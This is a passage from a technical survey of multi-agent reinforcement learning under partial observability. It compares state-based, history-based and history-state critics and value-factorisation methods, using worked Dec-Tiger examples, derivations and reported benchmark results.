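Their theorem states that whenever the state values satisfy the condition for every joint history, the gradient estimate from a state critic has at least as much variance as the one from a history critic. The difference is

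E[ Var(Q^π(s, a) | θ) · |∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ)|² ],

which cannot be negative. At the last step of Dec-Tiger, suppose both agents have heard "left" once and both open the right door. The history value is always 17.89. The state value is 20 in 97% of cases and −50 in the rest, which gives the same average with a standard deviation of about 12.

The theorem does not apply when the state value is biased. In the table for the second listen, the state critic gives 7.19 every time, while the history critic alternates between 13.34 and −10.78. The state critic's value is steadier because it leaves out what the agents heard. Lyu and colleagues therefore conclude only that a state critic cannot be better than a history critic in both bias and variance. These results also assume that the critics have learned their values exactly.

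### State values as a baseline

State values are commonly used as a baseline, which causes no bias. A program can play the episode to its end, add up the actual rewards, and subtract V(s), so it doesn't rely on the critic to predict future rewards. Lyu and colleagues name DICG and MAGIC as methods that do this, and confirm that their gradients are unbiased.

The reason is that an agent's action probabilities always sum to 1. Therefore

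Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) = ∇ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums are over the agent's actions. Given its history, the agent's choice does not depend on the hidden state, so multiplying every term by V(s) still gives zero. The baseline raises or lowers the scores of all actions together and leaves the average gradient unchanged, even if V(s) is badly wrong.

In the one-step advantage r + γV(s′) − V(s), subtracting V(s) therefore adds no bias. The bias comes from V(s′), which is used in place of the actual future rewards. In the four-step example, using actual returns with the same baseline of 8.80 would give an average advantage of 2.18 for listening and −21.51 for opening the door, so the actor would learn to listen.

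COMA's counterfactual average is also a harmless baseline, because it does not depend on the action the agent took. COMA can still be biased, because it subtracts this baseline from Q(s, a), which is a state value.

A baseline is there to reduce variance, and Lyu and colleagues consider it unclear whether state values do this as well as history values.

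## Critics that see the history, with or without the state

A state critic misleads actors because it gives one value to teams that have heard different things. A critic can avoid this by taking histories as its input. In their journal article, Lyu and colleagues analyse three such critics:

- An individual critic belongs to one agent and receives only that agent's history. It learns the individual-history value Qᵢ^π(θᵢ, aᵢ).
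- A joint-history critic serves the whole team and receives every agent's history. It learns Q^π(θ, a).
- A history-state critic receives the joint history and the true state. It learns Q^π(θ, s, a).

All three values are expected returns for the whole team under its current policy. The joint-history value has the Bellman equation given earlier. For one agent's history, the equation is

Qᵢ^π(θᵢ, aᵢ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ, aᵢ) + γ Σ P(oᵢ | θᵢ, aᵢ) Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | θᵢaᵢoᵢ) Qᵢ^π(θᵢaᵢoᵢ, a′ᵢ),

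where the sums run over the agent's next observation and next action, and Rᵢ is the team's reward averaged over the states and the teammates' actions that the agent cannot observe. With the state added to the joint history, the equation becomes

Q^π(θ, s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′, o | s, a) Σ π(a′ | θao) Q^π(θao, s′, a′).

Unlike the equation for a state critic, the last equation requires neither a timestep nor a special average over time, because the history θao determines the probability of each next joint action, whatever the state is.

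### Three critics with the same average gradient

Each critic supplies the weight W in the same formula for training an actor:

gᵢ = E[ W ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) ].

The individual and joint-history critics give the same result because the second factor depends only on θᵢ and aᵢ. Averaging first over everything agent i does not know gives

E[ Q^π(θ, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) ] = E[ E[Q^π(θ, a) | θᵢ, aᵢ] ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) ] = E[ Qᵢ^π(θᵢ, aᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) ].

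The final step follows because the inner average is the individual-history value. An individual critic does this averaging while it learns its values. With a joint-history critic, the averaging happens later, when the actor combines many updates.

Adding the state to the joint history leaves the gradient unbiased for a similar reason. The agents choose their actions from their histories alone, so once the joint history is known, their actions carry no further information about the state. Averaging over the joint belief therefore recovers the history value:

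Σₛ b(s) Q^π(θ, s, a) = Q^π(θ, a).

In three-step Dec-Tiger, after both agents have heard "left", the history-state values of the second listen are 14.70 and −30.33 for the two states. Their average, weighted by the joint belief, is the history value of 13.34.

### Where the noise goes

The three critics have the same average gradient, but individual updates can vary by different amounts. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the critics have learned their values exactly,

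Var(history-state) ≥ Var(joint history) ≥ Var(individual).

The gap between the joint-history and individual critics is

E[ Var(Q^π(θ, a) | θᵢ, aᵢ) · |∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ)|² ],

which is the variation in the joint value that agent i cannot predict from its own history and action. Some of it comes from teammates who choose at random. In the paper's Morning Game, one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3 and cereal with vodka earns 0. If the partner chooses at random, an individual critic always gives cereal a value of 1.5, while a joint critic alternates between 3 and 0.

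The rest comes from the teammates' private observations, as the last step of three-step Dec-Tiger shows. Suppose both agents follow the optimal policy and one has heard "left" twice, so it opens the right door. With probability 0.701, its partner heard the same and opens the same door, and the joint-history value is 19.93. With probability 0.255, the partner heard one of each and listens, and the value is 5.68. With probability 0.044, the partner heard "right" twice and opens the other door, and the value is −100. The average, 11.06, equals the individual-history value.

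| Critic | Average value | Standard deviation of the value | Typical distance of the actual reward from the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 11.06 | 0 | 26.4 |
| Joint history | 11.06 | 24.5 | 9.7 |
| History-state | 11.06 | 26.4 | 0 |

The actual reward has a standard deviation of 26.4 whichever critic the program uses. An individual critic must average out all this variation while it learns, but can then give the actor a steady score. A history-state critic has nothing to average out at this step, but its score changes with the tiger's position and the partner's action. This is why Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off in which the critics with the steadiest gradients in theory have the hardest values to learn.

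The theorem applies when the program multiplies the gradient by a Q-value. The pseudocode in the journal article learns V and uses the one-step advantage r + γV(next) − V(now). At the last step, this advantage is the actual reward minus V, so the last column of the table gives its standard deviation in the example when both agents follow a fixed policy without exploring. The order of the critics is reversed, and the history-state critic gives the steadiest signal, because V works as a baseline and a better-informed baseline removes more of the noise. The variance theorem alone is therefore not enough to predict which of these programs will train more smoothly.

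### Settling on a poor joint habit

An exact history value does not ensure that the agents find the best joint policy. Lyu and colleagues demonstrate this with the Climb Game, a one-step game that Claus and Boutilier published in 1998. There is no hidden state and nothing to observe. Each agent picks one of three actions, and the team receives the reward in the table:

| | Agent 1: u₁ | Agent 1: u₂ | Agent 1: u₃ |
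|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: u₁ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: u₂ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: u₃ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents get the best result, 11, when both choose u₁. But if they start by choosing at random, u₁ averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 for either agent. For agent 1, u₂ averages −7.67 and u₃ averages 3.67. For agent 2, u₂ averages −5.67 and u₃ averages 1.67. Both agents therefore learn to prefer u₃, which makes u₁ even less attractive.

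A joint critic can learn all nine rewards correctly, including the 11. The actors cannot use this, because agent 1's gradient still averages each column over agent 2's current policy. If agent 2 splits its remaining choices equally between u₂ and u₃, u₁ becomes agent 1's best choice only once agent 2 chooses u₁ about 65% of the time. A single controller that chooses both actions avoids this problem, and in the experiments it always found the 11.

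In 50 runs of each method, Lyu and colleagues found that teams with individual critics and teams with a joint critic both settled on u₃ together, for a reward of 5. They call this a shadowed equilibrium, though it is not strictly an equilibrium, because if agent 1 plays u₃, agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to u₂, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. An exact gradient would keep moving the agents toward u₂, though very slowly once they hardly ever try it. Choosing u₂ together is an equilibrium, but its reward is still 4 below the best possible.

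Dec-Tiger has the same trap, in which both agents get stuck opening the left door. Suppose neither agent has heard anything, and the first either listens or opens the left door. Counting only the immediate reward, the second agent does better by listening than by opening that door only if the first listens more than 41% of the time. If both listen less often than that, each has a reason to open the door more often.

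In the journal article's Dec-Tiger experiments, teams with a joint-history critic fell into this trap, while teams with individual critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the joint critic's noisier gradient, which makes each agent's behaviour harder for its partner to predict. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it for one-step advantages.

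A joint-history critic also did worse in Cleaner, a maze in which the team earns rewards for stepping on new cells. The agents should take different paths, but with the joint critic both took the longer one. In Move Box, two agents can push a heavy box to a near target for 10 points or a far one for 100. Neither individual critics nor a joint-history critic got the agents to the far target. On most of the other tasks, the two kinds of critic performed about equally well.

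### Training on Dec-Tiger, Box Pushing and Cleaner

In the 2022 paper, Lyu and colleagues directly compared three central critics. One received the state, one the joint history, and one both, joined into a single input. They trained the teams using standard advantage actor-critic with one-step advantages, and ran each method 20 times. The history-state critic used settings tuned for the joint-history critic, so tuning gave it no advantage.

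On Dec-Tiger, the joint-history critic clearly outperformed the state critic, and the history-state critic did best. This agrees with the earlier calculation, which showed that a state critic's one-step advantage gives agents no credit for what they learn by listening.

Box Pushing and Cleaner are grid worlds in which agents observe only the cells around them and have to estimate where their teammates are. Here too, the history-state critic clearly outperformed the other two, especially late in training. Evidently, neither the state nor the history alone was enough for the critic to learn good values in the time available.

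The paper presents these results as learning curves with means and standard deviations, which are better for ranking the methods than for estimating the exact differences between them. The Dec-Tiger result comes from the version in which opening a door ends the episode. The size of the gap could be quite different in the version that resets instead.

The later journal article extends the comparison but comes from the same research group, so it is not an independent replication. It adds a Predator and Prey task, in which the history-state critic again did best, but the critics performed similarly in most environments. Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task, because its gradient is unbiased and its values are usually easier to learn than those of a critic without the state.

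### Single-agent theory and what carries over

The 2022 paper credits Bono and colleagues (2018) with the history-state value for teams. The training method built on this value comes from Baisero and Amato's single-agent paper, *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021). "Asymmetric" means that the critic receives information the actor does not. An earlier asymmetric method, by Pinto and colleagues, trained robots with a critic that used only the state. Baisero and Amato point out that its camera images showed practically the whole workspace, so the tests gave little evidence about problems where an agent has to remember what it has seen.

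One of Baisero and Amato's test problems has four rooms, with a good exit and a bad one. The colour of a beacon indicates which exit is good, so the agent has to find the beacon and remember its colour. The state includes the positions of the agent and the exits, but not whether the agent has already seen the beacon. They therefore give the critic both the history and the state, and prove that this preserves the policy gradient. In their experiments, this method learned better policies, learned faster, or both, compared with critics that used only the history or only the state.

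Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that the extra input need not be the full state. Let i be any signal whose probabilities depend on the state, such as an additional sensor reading. Then

E[ Q^π(θ, i, a) | θ ] = Q^π(θ, a),

so adding i to the history causes no bias. The signal could even be the action that an expert who sees the state would choose. Since every such signal gives the right average gradient, the remaining question is which one helps the critic learn. Ebi and colleagues propose one test to apply before training and another to apply afterwards, based on how much a signal improves the predicted values. In their experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

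These are single-agent results, but their argument about bias carries over to a team. If the teammates' policies are fixed, agent i faces a single-agent problem whose hidden state consists of s and the teammates' histories. The team's history-state critic then takes agent i's own history and this entire hidden state as input, as in Baisero and Amato's method. A joint-history critic leaves out s, so the teammates' histories give it a partial signal of the kind Ebi and colleagues allow. Neither critic biases agent i's update. Results about convergence speed do not carry over in the same way, because the teammates' policies change during training, which changes agent i's problem.

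Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, address efficiency, mostly for single agents. They first examine a different use of the state, which is to train an expert that sees it and then train the actor to imitate that expert. They show that this can fail to produce a near-optimal policy, even when observations are reasonably informative. Dec-Tiger is an extreme example, because the expert always opens the treasure door without listening. An actor that copied it would open a door before hearing anything, choosing each one half the time. Two such actors would open different doors in half of all games, and their average reward across all games would be −57.5.

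Cai and colleagues then develop an actor-critic method that learns to estimate the belief and uses it to weight its values. When observations are informative enough, the number of training samples it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and its computing time grows somewhat faster. They also prove results for several agents that can share part of their information. Dec-Tiger is harder in this respect because its agents share nothing while they act.

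### Compressed histories

The proofs so far assume that a critic can distinguish every history. A table can do this in a short game, but the number of histories grows exponentially with time, so in practice programs compress them. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers and updates it after each action and observation. An attention network takes a window of past observations and learns how much weight to give each one. Either network can lose a distinction that matters, and the critic then gives the same value to histories that should have different values.

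Dec-Tiger shows how much harm this can do. Suppose both agents follow the optimal policy with perfect memory, but one agent's critic retains only the latest sound. It cannot distinguish "left, left" from "right, left". The table gives the average value such a critic would learn for two actions, along with the effect of adding the state and averaging over the agent's belief:

| Critic's input | Open right at the last of 3 steps, after "left, left" | Same action, after "right, left" | Listen at the third of 4 steps, after "left, left" | Same action, after "right, left" |
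|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full individual history | 11.06 | −42.32 | 10.99 | 2.42 |
| Latest sound | −2.55 | −2.55 | 8.80 | 8.80 |
| Latest sound and state | 11.06 | −42.32 | 10.03 | 5.21 |

At the last step, listening is worth 3.72 after either history. A critic that retains only the latest sound therefore ranks listening above opening the right-hand door even when the agent has heard "left" twice, although opening is then worth 7.34 more. A history critic that retains too little of the history can mislead an actor as badly as a state critic does.

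Adding the state corrects the error completely at the last step, because only the tiger's position and the partner's action still affect the reward. One step earlier in the four-step game, it corrects only part of the error, because the agent's next action depends on all the sounds it has heard and the critic's input still lacks one of them. A history-state critic is therefore guaranteed to be unbiased only if its memory retains everything the actors use to choose their actions.

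A critic can learn the wrong values even when it shares the actor's compressed memory. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses this case for a single agent with a fixed rule for updating its memory, z. The actor chooses from z alone, so Q^π(z, a) would be the right value for training it. But a critic usually learns from its own estimate of the next memory's value, which averages over every history that leads to that memory. If the memory holds only the latest sound, an agent that hears "left" and then "right" ends up with the same memory as one that hears "right" twice. The critic then uses the average value of both histories to judge what happened after "left", and even unlimited training does not remove this error.

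Lambrechts and colleagues call this confusion aliasing. They measure it by the distance between the true belief, given the full history, and the belief given only z. In the example with two sounds, an agent that has heard "left, left" should assign probability 0.97 to the tiger being on the left, and one that has heard "right, left" should assign 0.5. Given only the latest sound, both would assign 0.85.

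Their upper bound on the error of a critic without the state has four terms, which come from limited training, the limits of a linear value function, differences between the situations that the program samples and those it uses to estimate later values, and aliasing. If the critic also receives the state, the aliasing term disappears, because s and z together determine the probabilities of everything that follows. A similar term disappears from the bound on the actor's performance.

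However, another term in the actor's bound can grow: the error in matching the critic's advantages with a linear function of the actor's features. This error may be larger when the critic sees the state, because its advantages then differ between states that the actor cannot tell apart. The bounds are also only upper limits on the error, so removing a term does not prove that a critic with the state always learns faster. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that the state should help most when the memory fails to distinguish many different beliefs.

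For a team, the critic would need the state and all the agents' memories to get the same benefit, since a teammate's next action depends on its own memory. Lyu and colleagues note that a joint-history critic's input grows at least linearly with the number of agents, and exponentially in the worst case, while an individual critic's input can stay the same size. Identical agents can also share one individual critic. In Capture Target, where two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the joint-history critic fell further behind the individual critics when the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12.

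The theory is less complete for memories learned during training. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) reviews this work and describes the explanations for why the state helps recurrent actor-critic methods as hypotheses. Lambrechts and colleagues expect their argument to be relevant to these memories too, since a recurrent network starts training with a memory that confuses many histories and may never learn to separate them all.

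## Team Q-learning that mixes state and history

In actor-critic training, the critic can use information the actor doesn't have, because the two are separate functions. Ordinary Q-learning has only one function, which the agent uses to pick the action with the highest Q-value, so the Q-value can depend only on what the agent knows when it acts. Two families of methods work around this limit for teams. One combines the agents' Q-values into a team value during training, and the other trains a separate central value for the agents to learn from.

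### Splitting a team value into parts

In value factorisation, each agent i learns a function Qᵢ(θᵢ, aᵢ) of its own history and action. A central function combines these into a team value Q(θ, a), and training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the squared error

[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(θao, a′) − Q(θ, a) ]².

The combination has to satisfy a condition that Son and colleagues named individual-global max (IGM) in 2019:

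argmaxₐ Q(θ, a) = ⟨argmax Q₁(θ₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(θₙ, aₙ)⟩.

Each agent's best action must be its part of the team's best joint action. The program can then find the team's maximum Q-value with one small search per agent. The agents can also reach the maximum in the training target with their private histories, unlike the maximum in Q_POMDP. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the agents' functions utilities because they only rank actions and need not equal any expected return.

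The main methods differ in how they combine the utilities and in where they use the state.

VDN (Value-Decomposition Networks) does not use the state. It adds up the agents' individual Q-values: Q(θ, a) = Σ Qᵢ(θᵢ, aᵢ). Sunehag, Lever and colleagues designed it partly to prevent "lazy agents", which leave the work to a teammate (*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, 2017).

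QMIX, published in 2018, replaces the sum with a learned function f(Q₁, …, Qₙ, s) that never decreases when a utility increases. A second network takes the state s as input and outputs the weights of f.

Weighted QMIX keeps this monotonic function but gives better joint actions more weight in the training error. It also learns a central value without the monotonic restriction.

QPLEX splits each utility into Vᵢ(θᵢ) = max Qᵢ(θᵢ, aᵢ) and an advantage Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Vᵢ, which is zero for the agent's best action and negative for the others. The team value is

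Q = Σ [ wᵢVᵢ + bᵢ + λᵢwᵢAᵢ ], with wᵢ and λᵢ positive.

In the published theory, wᵢ and bᵢ depend on the joint history, and λᵢ depends on the joint history and joint action. The code uses the state instead of the joint history.

The notation often doesn't show that the team value depends on both state and history. For example, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the team value as a function of only the state and joint action, although the utilities inside it depend on histories.

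### Why the true values do not fit

The true history values of Dec-Tiger violate IGM. As the two-step game showed, the best joint action after an agent hears "left" depends on what its partner heard, so no single action for that agent is always part of the best joint action. Even a method that can represent every function satisfying IGM must therefore distort the values.

Suppose the utilities favour listening, which is the best decision rule. The team value of listening must then be at least as high as that of opening, even after both agents have heard "left", when the true values are −2 for listening and 17.89 for opening. If the training data contain every joint action equally often, the closest fit gives both actions a value of about 7.9, so the first listen appears to be worth 3.4 instead of −4. Q_POMDP overestimates this value in the same way but by more, giving 10.8. The fit's error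 is smaller still if the agents mostly listen during training, because the fitted value then stays closer to −2.

Monotonic mixing also limits which values QMIX can represent. At the second step of the three-step game, with the tiger on the left, listening again is worth 14.70 if both agents heard "left" and −10.78 if only the second agent did. A monotonic function can reproduce these values only if the first agent's utility for listening is higher after "left" than after "right". With the tiger on the right, the same two histories give −30.33 and −10.78, so that utility would have to be lower after "left". The utility does not depend on the state, so QMIX cannot reproduce both pairs of values.

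Inaccurate Q-values can still rank actions correctly. This happens at the last step of the three-step game when VDN is trained on joint actions chosen uniformly at random. After both agents have heard "left" twice, VDN's closest sum of per-agent values is −4.74 for opening the right-hand door together and −16.44 for listening together, while the true values are 19.93 and −2. Each agent still follows the optimal policy at this step, opening the correct door after two matching sounds and listening after mixed ones.

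### When the combining function may see the state

The theory behind these methods used histories, while most of the programs used the state. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2025), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether the guarantees survive the change. Once the state enters, the team value is a history-state value Q(θ, s, a), and they restate the condition for its average over the joint belief:

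argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(θ, s, a) = ⟨argmax Q₁(θ₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(θₙ, aₙ)⟩.

QMIX satisfies an apparently more dangerous condition, in which the agents' choices maximise the team value in every state. With an unrestricted value, the agents would have to choose as an informed controller would, which in Dec-Tiger means opening the treasure door. In QMIX, however, f is highest in any state when every utility is at its maximum, and the utilities depend only on histories. The state can therefore change how high the team value is but not which joint action maximises it, so the same joint action also maximises any average over states, including the average over the joint belief.

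A similar proof covers QPLEX, because its weights on the advantages are positive in every state. VDN needs no proof. The argument fails for weighted QMIX, whose original analysis assumes that the agents can observe the state. Marchesini and colleagues know of no proof that weighted QMIX is sound under partial observability.

These results show that the state adds no inconsistency between training and execution, but they don't show that the agents learn the best actions. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the state influences the learned values, and that the restrictions on the combining function cause a bias broad enough to include any bias from the state.

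In theory, QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies IGM, but the implemented version cannot, because it uses the state in place of the joint history. When agent 1 departs from its best action and its teammate does not, the team loses λ₁w₁A₁, averaged over the joint belief. If two of the teammate's possible histories give the same joint belief, this average is the same for both, even if the departure should lose 10 points in one case and 50 in the other. Weights that depend on the joint history could distinguish the two cases.

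Marchesini and colleagues propose DuelMIX, which restores the joint history. Its weights on the advantages depend on θ, s and a, and its weights on the agents' values depend on θ and s. The weights on the values may be negative because they do not affect the choice of action. Each agent also learns Vᵢ and Aᵢ as separate outputs instead of deriving both from one Q-value. When its output is averaged over the joint belief, DuelMIX can represent every team value that satisfies the condition.

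Baisero, Liu and colleagues reach the same range of functions more simply with a method called QFIX:

Q(θ, a) = w(θ, a) · A(θ, a) + b(θ), with w positive,

where A is the joint advantage from VDN or QMIX. The formula works because IGM requires only that the joint advantage be negative exactly when at least one agent departs from its best action. How negative it is can vary freely, and w sets that amount. The range again becomes incomplete if w and b depend only on the state and joint action.

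### Testing what the state contributes

Marchesini and colleagues ran each method ten times on Box Pushing and on SMACLite, a lighter version of the StarCraft combat benchmark. In Box Pushing, two agents on a 30 × 30 grid see only the cell in front of them. The team earns 100 for pushing a large box to the goal together and 10 for a small box, which one agent can push. With QMIX, QPLEX and the related method Qatten, the agents wandered until one of them delivered a small box. With DuelMIX, both agents went straight to small boxes and pushed them at the same time. This was better, but the agents still did not learn to deliver the large box.

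In SMACLite, a return of 20 means that the team defeated all its enemies. DuelMIX had the highest average return on most of the seven maps. The researchers then replaced the state in the combining function with random noise or with a constant, neither of which carries any information about the battle. The table gives the average returns in the order state / noise / constant:

| Method | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5s10z | 7sz |
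|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 16.0 / 12.4 / 11.4 | 15.8 / 9.2 / 8.0 | 16.7 / 12.7 / 12.0 |
| Qatten | 12.2 / 11.8 / 11.7 | 16.5 / 12.0 / 11.9 | 10.7 / 11.3 / 11.2 |
| QPLEX | 17.4 / 13.9 / 14.4 | 16.4 / 16.4 / 17.1 | 16.3 / 14.1 / 12.5 |
| DuelMIX | 18.6 / 17.2 / 17.0 | 19.0 / 19.3 / 19.2 | 19.1 / 17.5 / 17.9 |

On 5s10z, QPLEX and DuelMIX did as well without the state as with it. After further tuning on that map, QPLEX reached 18.0 with noise in place of the state and 18.3 with a constant, compared with about 16 with the state. QMIX improved to 14.5 with noise and 14.7 with a constant, still below the 15.8 it reached with the state. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that uninformative inputs can match or beat the state in certain scenarios, but the evidence comes mainly from this map. On the other two, QMIX, QPLEX and DuelMIX all had higher average returns with the state.

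Baisero, Liu and colleagues tested QFIX on nine scenarios of SMACv2, a newer StarCraft benchmark, with five runs of each method per scenario. QFIX improved on VDN and QMIX, and its average results were at least slightly better than QPLEX's. Its smallest combining networks had 19,000 to 138,000 parameters, compared with 126,000 to 882,000 for QPLEX, so a larger network does not explain the gain.

### A central value as a regression target

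Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, drop the combining function altogether. Their method, Dec-ADQN, learns a central value U(θ, s, a) and a separate Q-value for each agent. All of them learn from the same target,

y = r + γU(θao, s′, π(θao)),

where π(θao) is the joint action that results when each agent takes the best action according to its own Q-value. The central value is therefore a history-state value. In the program, a recurrent network reads all the agents' observations and actions, and its output is then joined with the state.

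Each agent's Q-value has to predict y from θᵢ and aᵢ alone. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of y given those inputs, so for fixed policies and an exact U,

Qᵢ(θᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ U^π(θ, s, a) | θᵢ, aᵢ ].

This is the individual-history value, the same quantity that an individual critic learns.

A state value is also an average, but over histories, including the agent's own. Dec-ADQN averages only over what the agent does not know. In the four-step game, it would therefore keep the values 10.99 and 2.42 for a third listen separate, whereas a state critic merges them into 8.80. Unlike utilities, Dec-ADQN's Q-values are meaningful on their own and do not have to combine into a team value.

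### If the central value saw only the state

If U did not take the joint history as input, the target would be r + γU(s′, π(θao)). It would still depend partly on the histories, because the agents use theirs to choose the next joint action. If U also receives the time step, the target is exact when two steps remain, since the value at the last step is just the reward. When more than two steps remain, the target can reverse the ranking of actions.

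In five-step Dec-Tiger, the best policy is to listen four times and open a door if at least three of the four sounds agree. Suppose the agents follow this policy and only occasionally try another action. At the third step, one agent has heard "left" twice and considers opening the right door while its partner listens:

| The agent's action | Expected immediate reward | Value with a state-only U | Actual value |
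|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −2 | 11.03 | 12.03 |
| Open the right door | 5.68 | 18.71 | −16.44 |

The actual value of opening is calculated for an agent that then listens until the end. The state-only U gives the fourth step the same value, 13.03, wherever the tiger is and whatever happened before. Unlike a central value that includes the joint history, it does not reflect that opening the door has reset the tiger and that the partner, unaware of this, will keep counting outdated sounds.

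Experiments with one agent support the same conclusion. In *Asymmetric DQN for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Baisero, Daley and Amato (2022) introduced the single-agent method behind Dec-ADQN and compared it with a version whose central value used only the state. They ran each method 20 times on five tasks that require memory and information gathering. In two of them, Heaven-Hell-3 and Heaven-Hell-4, the agent must visit a priest to learn which exit leads to heaven. Only the versions that used both history and state made substantial progress on these two tasks, and they reached optimal performance. The state-only versions beat ordinary Q-learning on only one of the five tasks, a four-room maze that no method solved reliably.

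### Person-by-person optimality

For a single agent, Baisero, Daley and Amato prove that an exact version of their method converges to an optimal policy. The corresponding theorem for Dec-ADQN is weaker. It covers a finite problem in which the program evaluates the current joint policy exactly, computes every agent's Q-value exactly, and then improves one agent's policy while holding the others fixed. These updates never lower the team's return, and the process ends in a person-by-person optimal policy, which no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. Radner described this kind of optimum for teams in 1962.

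Every optimal joint policy is person-by-person optimal, but so are some poor ones, such as the policy in which both Dec-Tiger agents always open the left door. That policy gives the team −45 over three steps, while the optimum is 5.19. The theorem allows Dec-ADQN to converge to this policy. The agents' Q-values would still be correct, because each one describes what happens when one agent changes its action and the other keeps its policy.

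The practical algorithm also updates all agents at once, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose one agent always opens the left door and the other always opens the right. Each agent's best response is to switch to its partner's door. If only one switches, the team improves from −100 to −15 per step, but if both switch, they still open different doors and the team still gets −100. Bhati and colleagues acknowledge that steady improvement and convergence need not hold once neural networks learn everything together.

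None of the papers on DuelMIX, QFIX and Dec-ADQN reports a test on Dec-Tiger. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) does adapt the problem as a benchmark, and keeps the rule that a listening agent does not learn of a reset. An older thesis, *Exploring the effects of conditioning Independent Q-Learners on the sufficient plan-time statistic* (Mandersloot, 2020), tests Q-learning on the original problem. Mandersloot trained two separate Q-learners on the three-step game, with 50 runs of a million training iterations for each design. Some learners saw only their own histories, and others also received the occupancy state, which is the distribution over states and joint histories.

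| Input | Network | Runs that found the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | Linear | 44 of 50 |
| Own history | One hidden layer | 22 of 50 |
| Own history and occupancy state | Linear | 20 of 50 |
| Own history and occupancy state | One hidden layer | 22 of 50 |

Once both agents had settled on opening the same door at some step, they kept doing so. Knowing the distribution of the partner's histories did not help, because each agent still changed only its own actions. Mandersloot overcame this by treating the agents' decisions as a sequence, so that the second agent's Q-value also took the first agent's current decision rule as input. The learners then consistently found the optimal policy. The first agent could now evaluate a change in its own rule together with its partner's reply, which person-by-person improvement does not allow.

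### Results in kitchens and battles

Bhati and colleagues compared Dec-ADQN with VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and independent Q-learning, using five runs per method. In OvercookedV2, two agents with a narrow view of a kitchen prepare and deliver soup. Dec-ADQN matched or beat the other methods on all five layouts. The differences were small in the two kitchens where the agents can work largely on their own, and clearer in the three that require close coordination. In Counter Circuit, the agents learned to pass ingredients over a counter in some Dec-ADQN runs, and learned the slower strategy of walking around it in others. VDN was the only other method to deliver any soup there, and its agents always walked around the counter.

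On SMAX, another reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, Dec-ADQN was competitive on most of the nine maps, but it did worse than the factorisation methods on the two maps with random unit types and starting positions. Bhati and colleagues suggest that each agent has to average over too many possible situations on these two maps. Dec-ADQN improved when they removed some of the randomness, though they note that this might also help the other methods.

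## When a state-based value does no harm

Many teams trained with state-based critics perform well. The actors learn from a critic that is itself only partly trained, so a slightly biased value learned well from a compact state may be more useful than an unbiased one learned badly from long histories.

Robotics provides some support for this view. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several drones learn to carry a load hanging from cables. Training worked better with a critic that received the global state than with a local critic, which never reached the same performance and collapsed at the end. This shows that state information can help a critic, but it doesn't show that the state can replace the history.

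### When the two values agree

A state critic is unbiased if, for every joint history θ that can lead to state s,

Q^π(θ, s, a) = Q^π(s, a).

Lyu and colleagues give this condition in their journal article. It means that once the state and joint action are known, the history has no further effect on the expected return. Rewards and transitions never depend on the history, so it can affect the return only through the agents' later choices.

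The condition holds if every agent sees the state and bases its actions only on the state. In the football simulator Google Research Football, each player's observation contains the full state. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) therefore makes no distinction there between a central critic and an individual one.

The condition can also hold when agents see only part of the state but have reactive policies, which use only the latest observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, although they are optimal in some simpler problems. Suppose that each state s fixes what the agents observe, f(s). The history-state value is then

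Q^π(θ, s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | f(s′)) Q^π(θao, s′, a′).

At the last step, only R(s, a) remains, which does not depend on θ. If the value one step later does not depend on the history, nothing on the right-hand side does, so the current value does not either. Repeating this argument backwards covers every earlier step. With a fixed horizon, the critic also needs the time step. According to Lyu and colleagues, this independence from history explains why MADDPG is unbiased in the particle simulations its creators used.

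When observations are noisy, a state-based value can hide differences in expected return even if the policy is reactive. Suppose two Dec-Tiger agents both listen, then open the door opposite the sound they just heard. This two-step policy is poor, but it is reactive. With the tiger on the left, the team earns 20 if both agents heard "left", −50 if both heard "right" and −100 if they heard different sides. A critic that learns V(s) gives −12.18 in all three cases.

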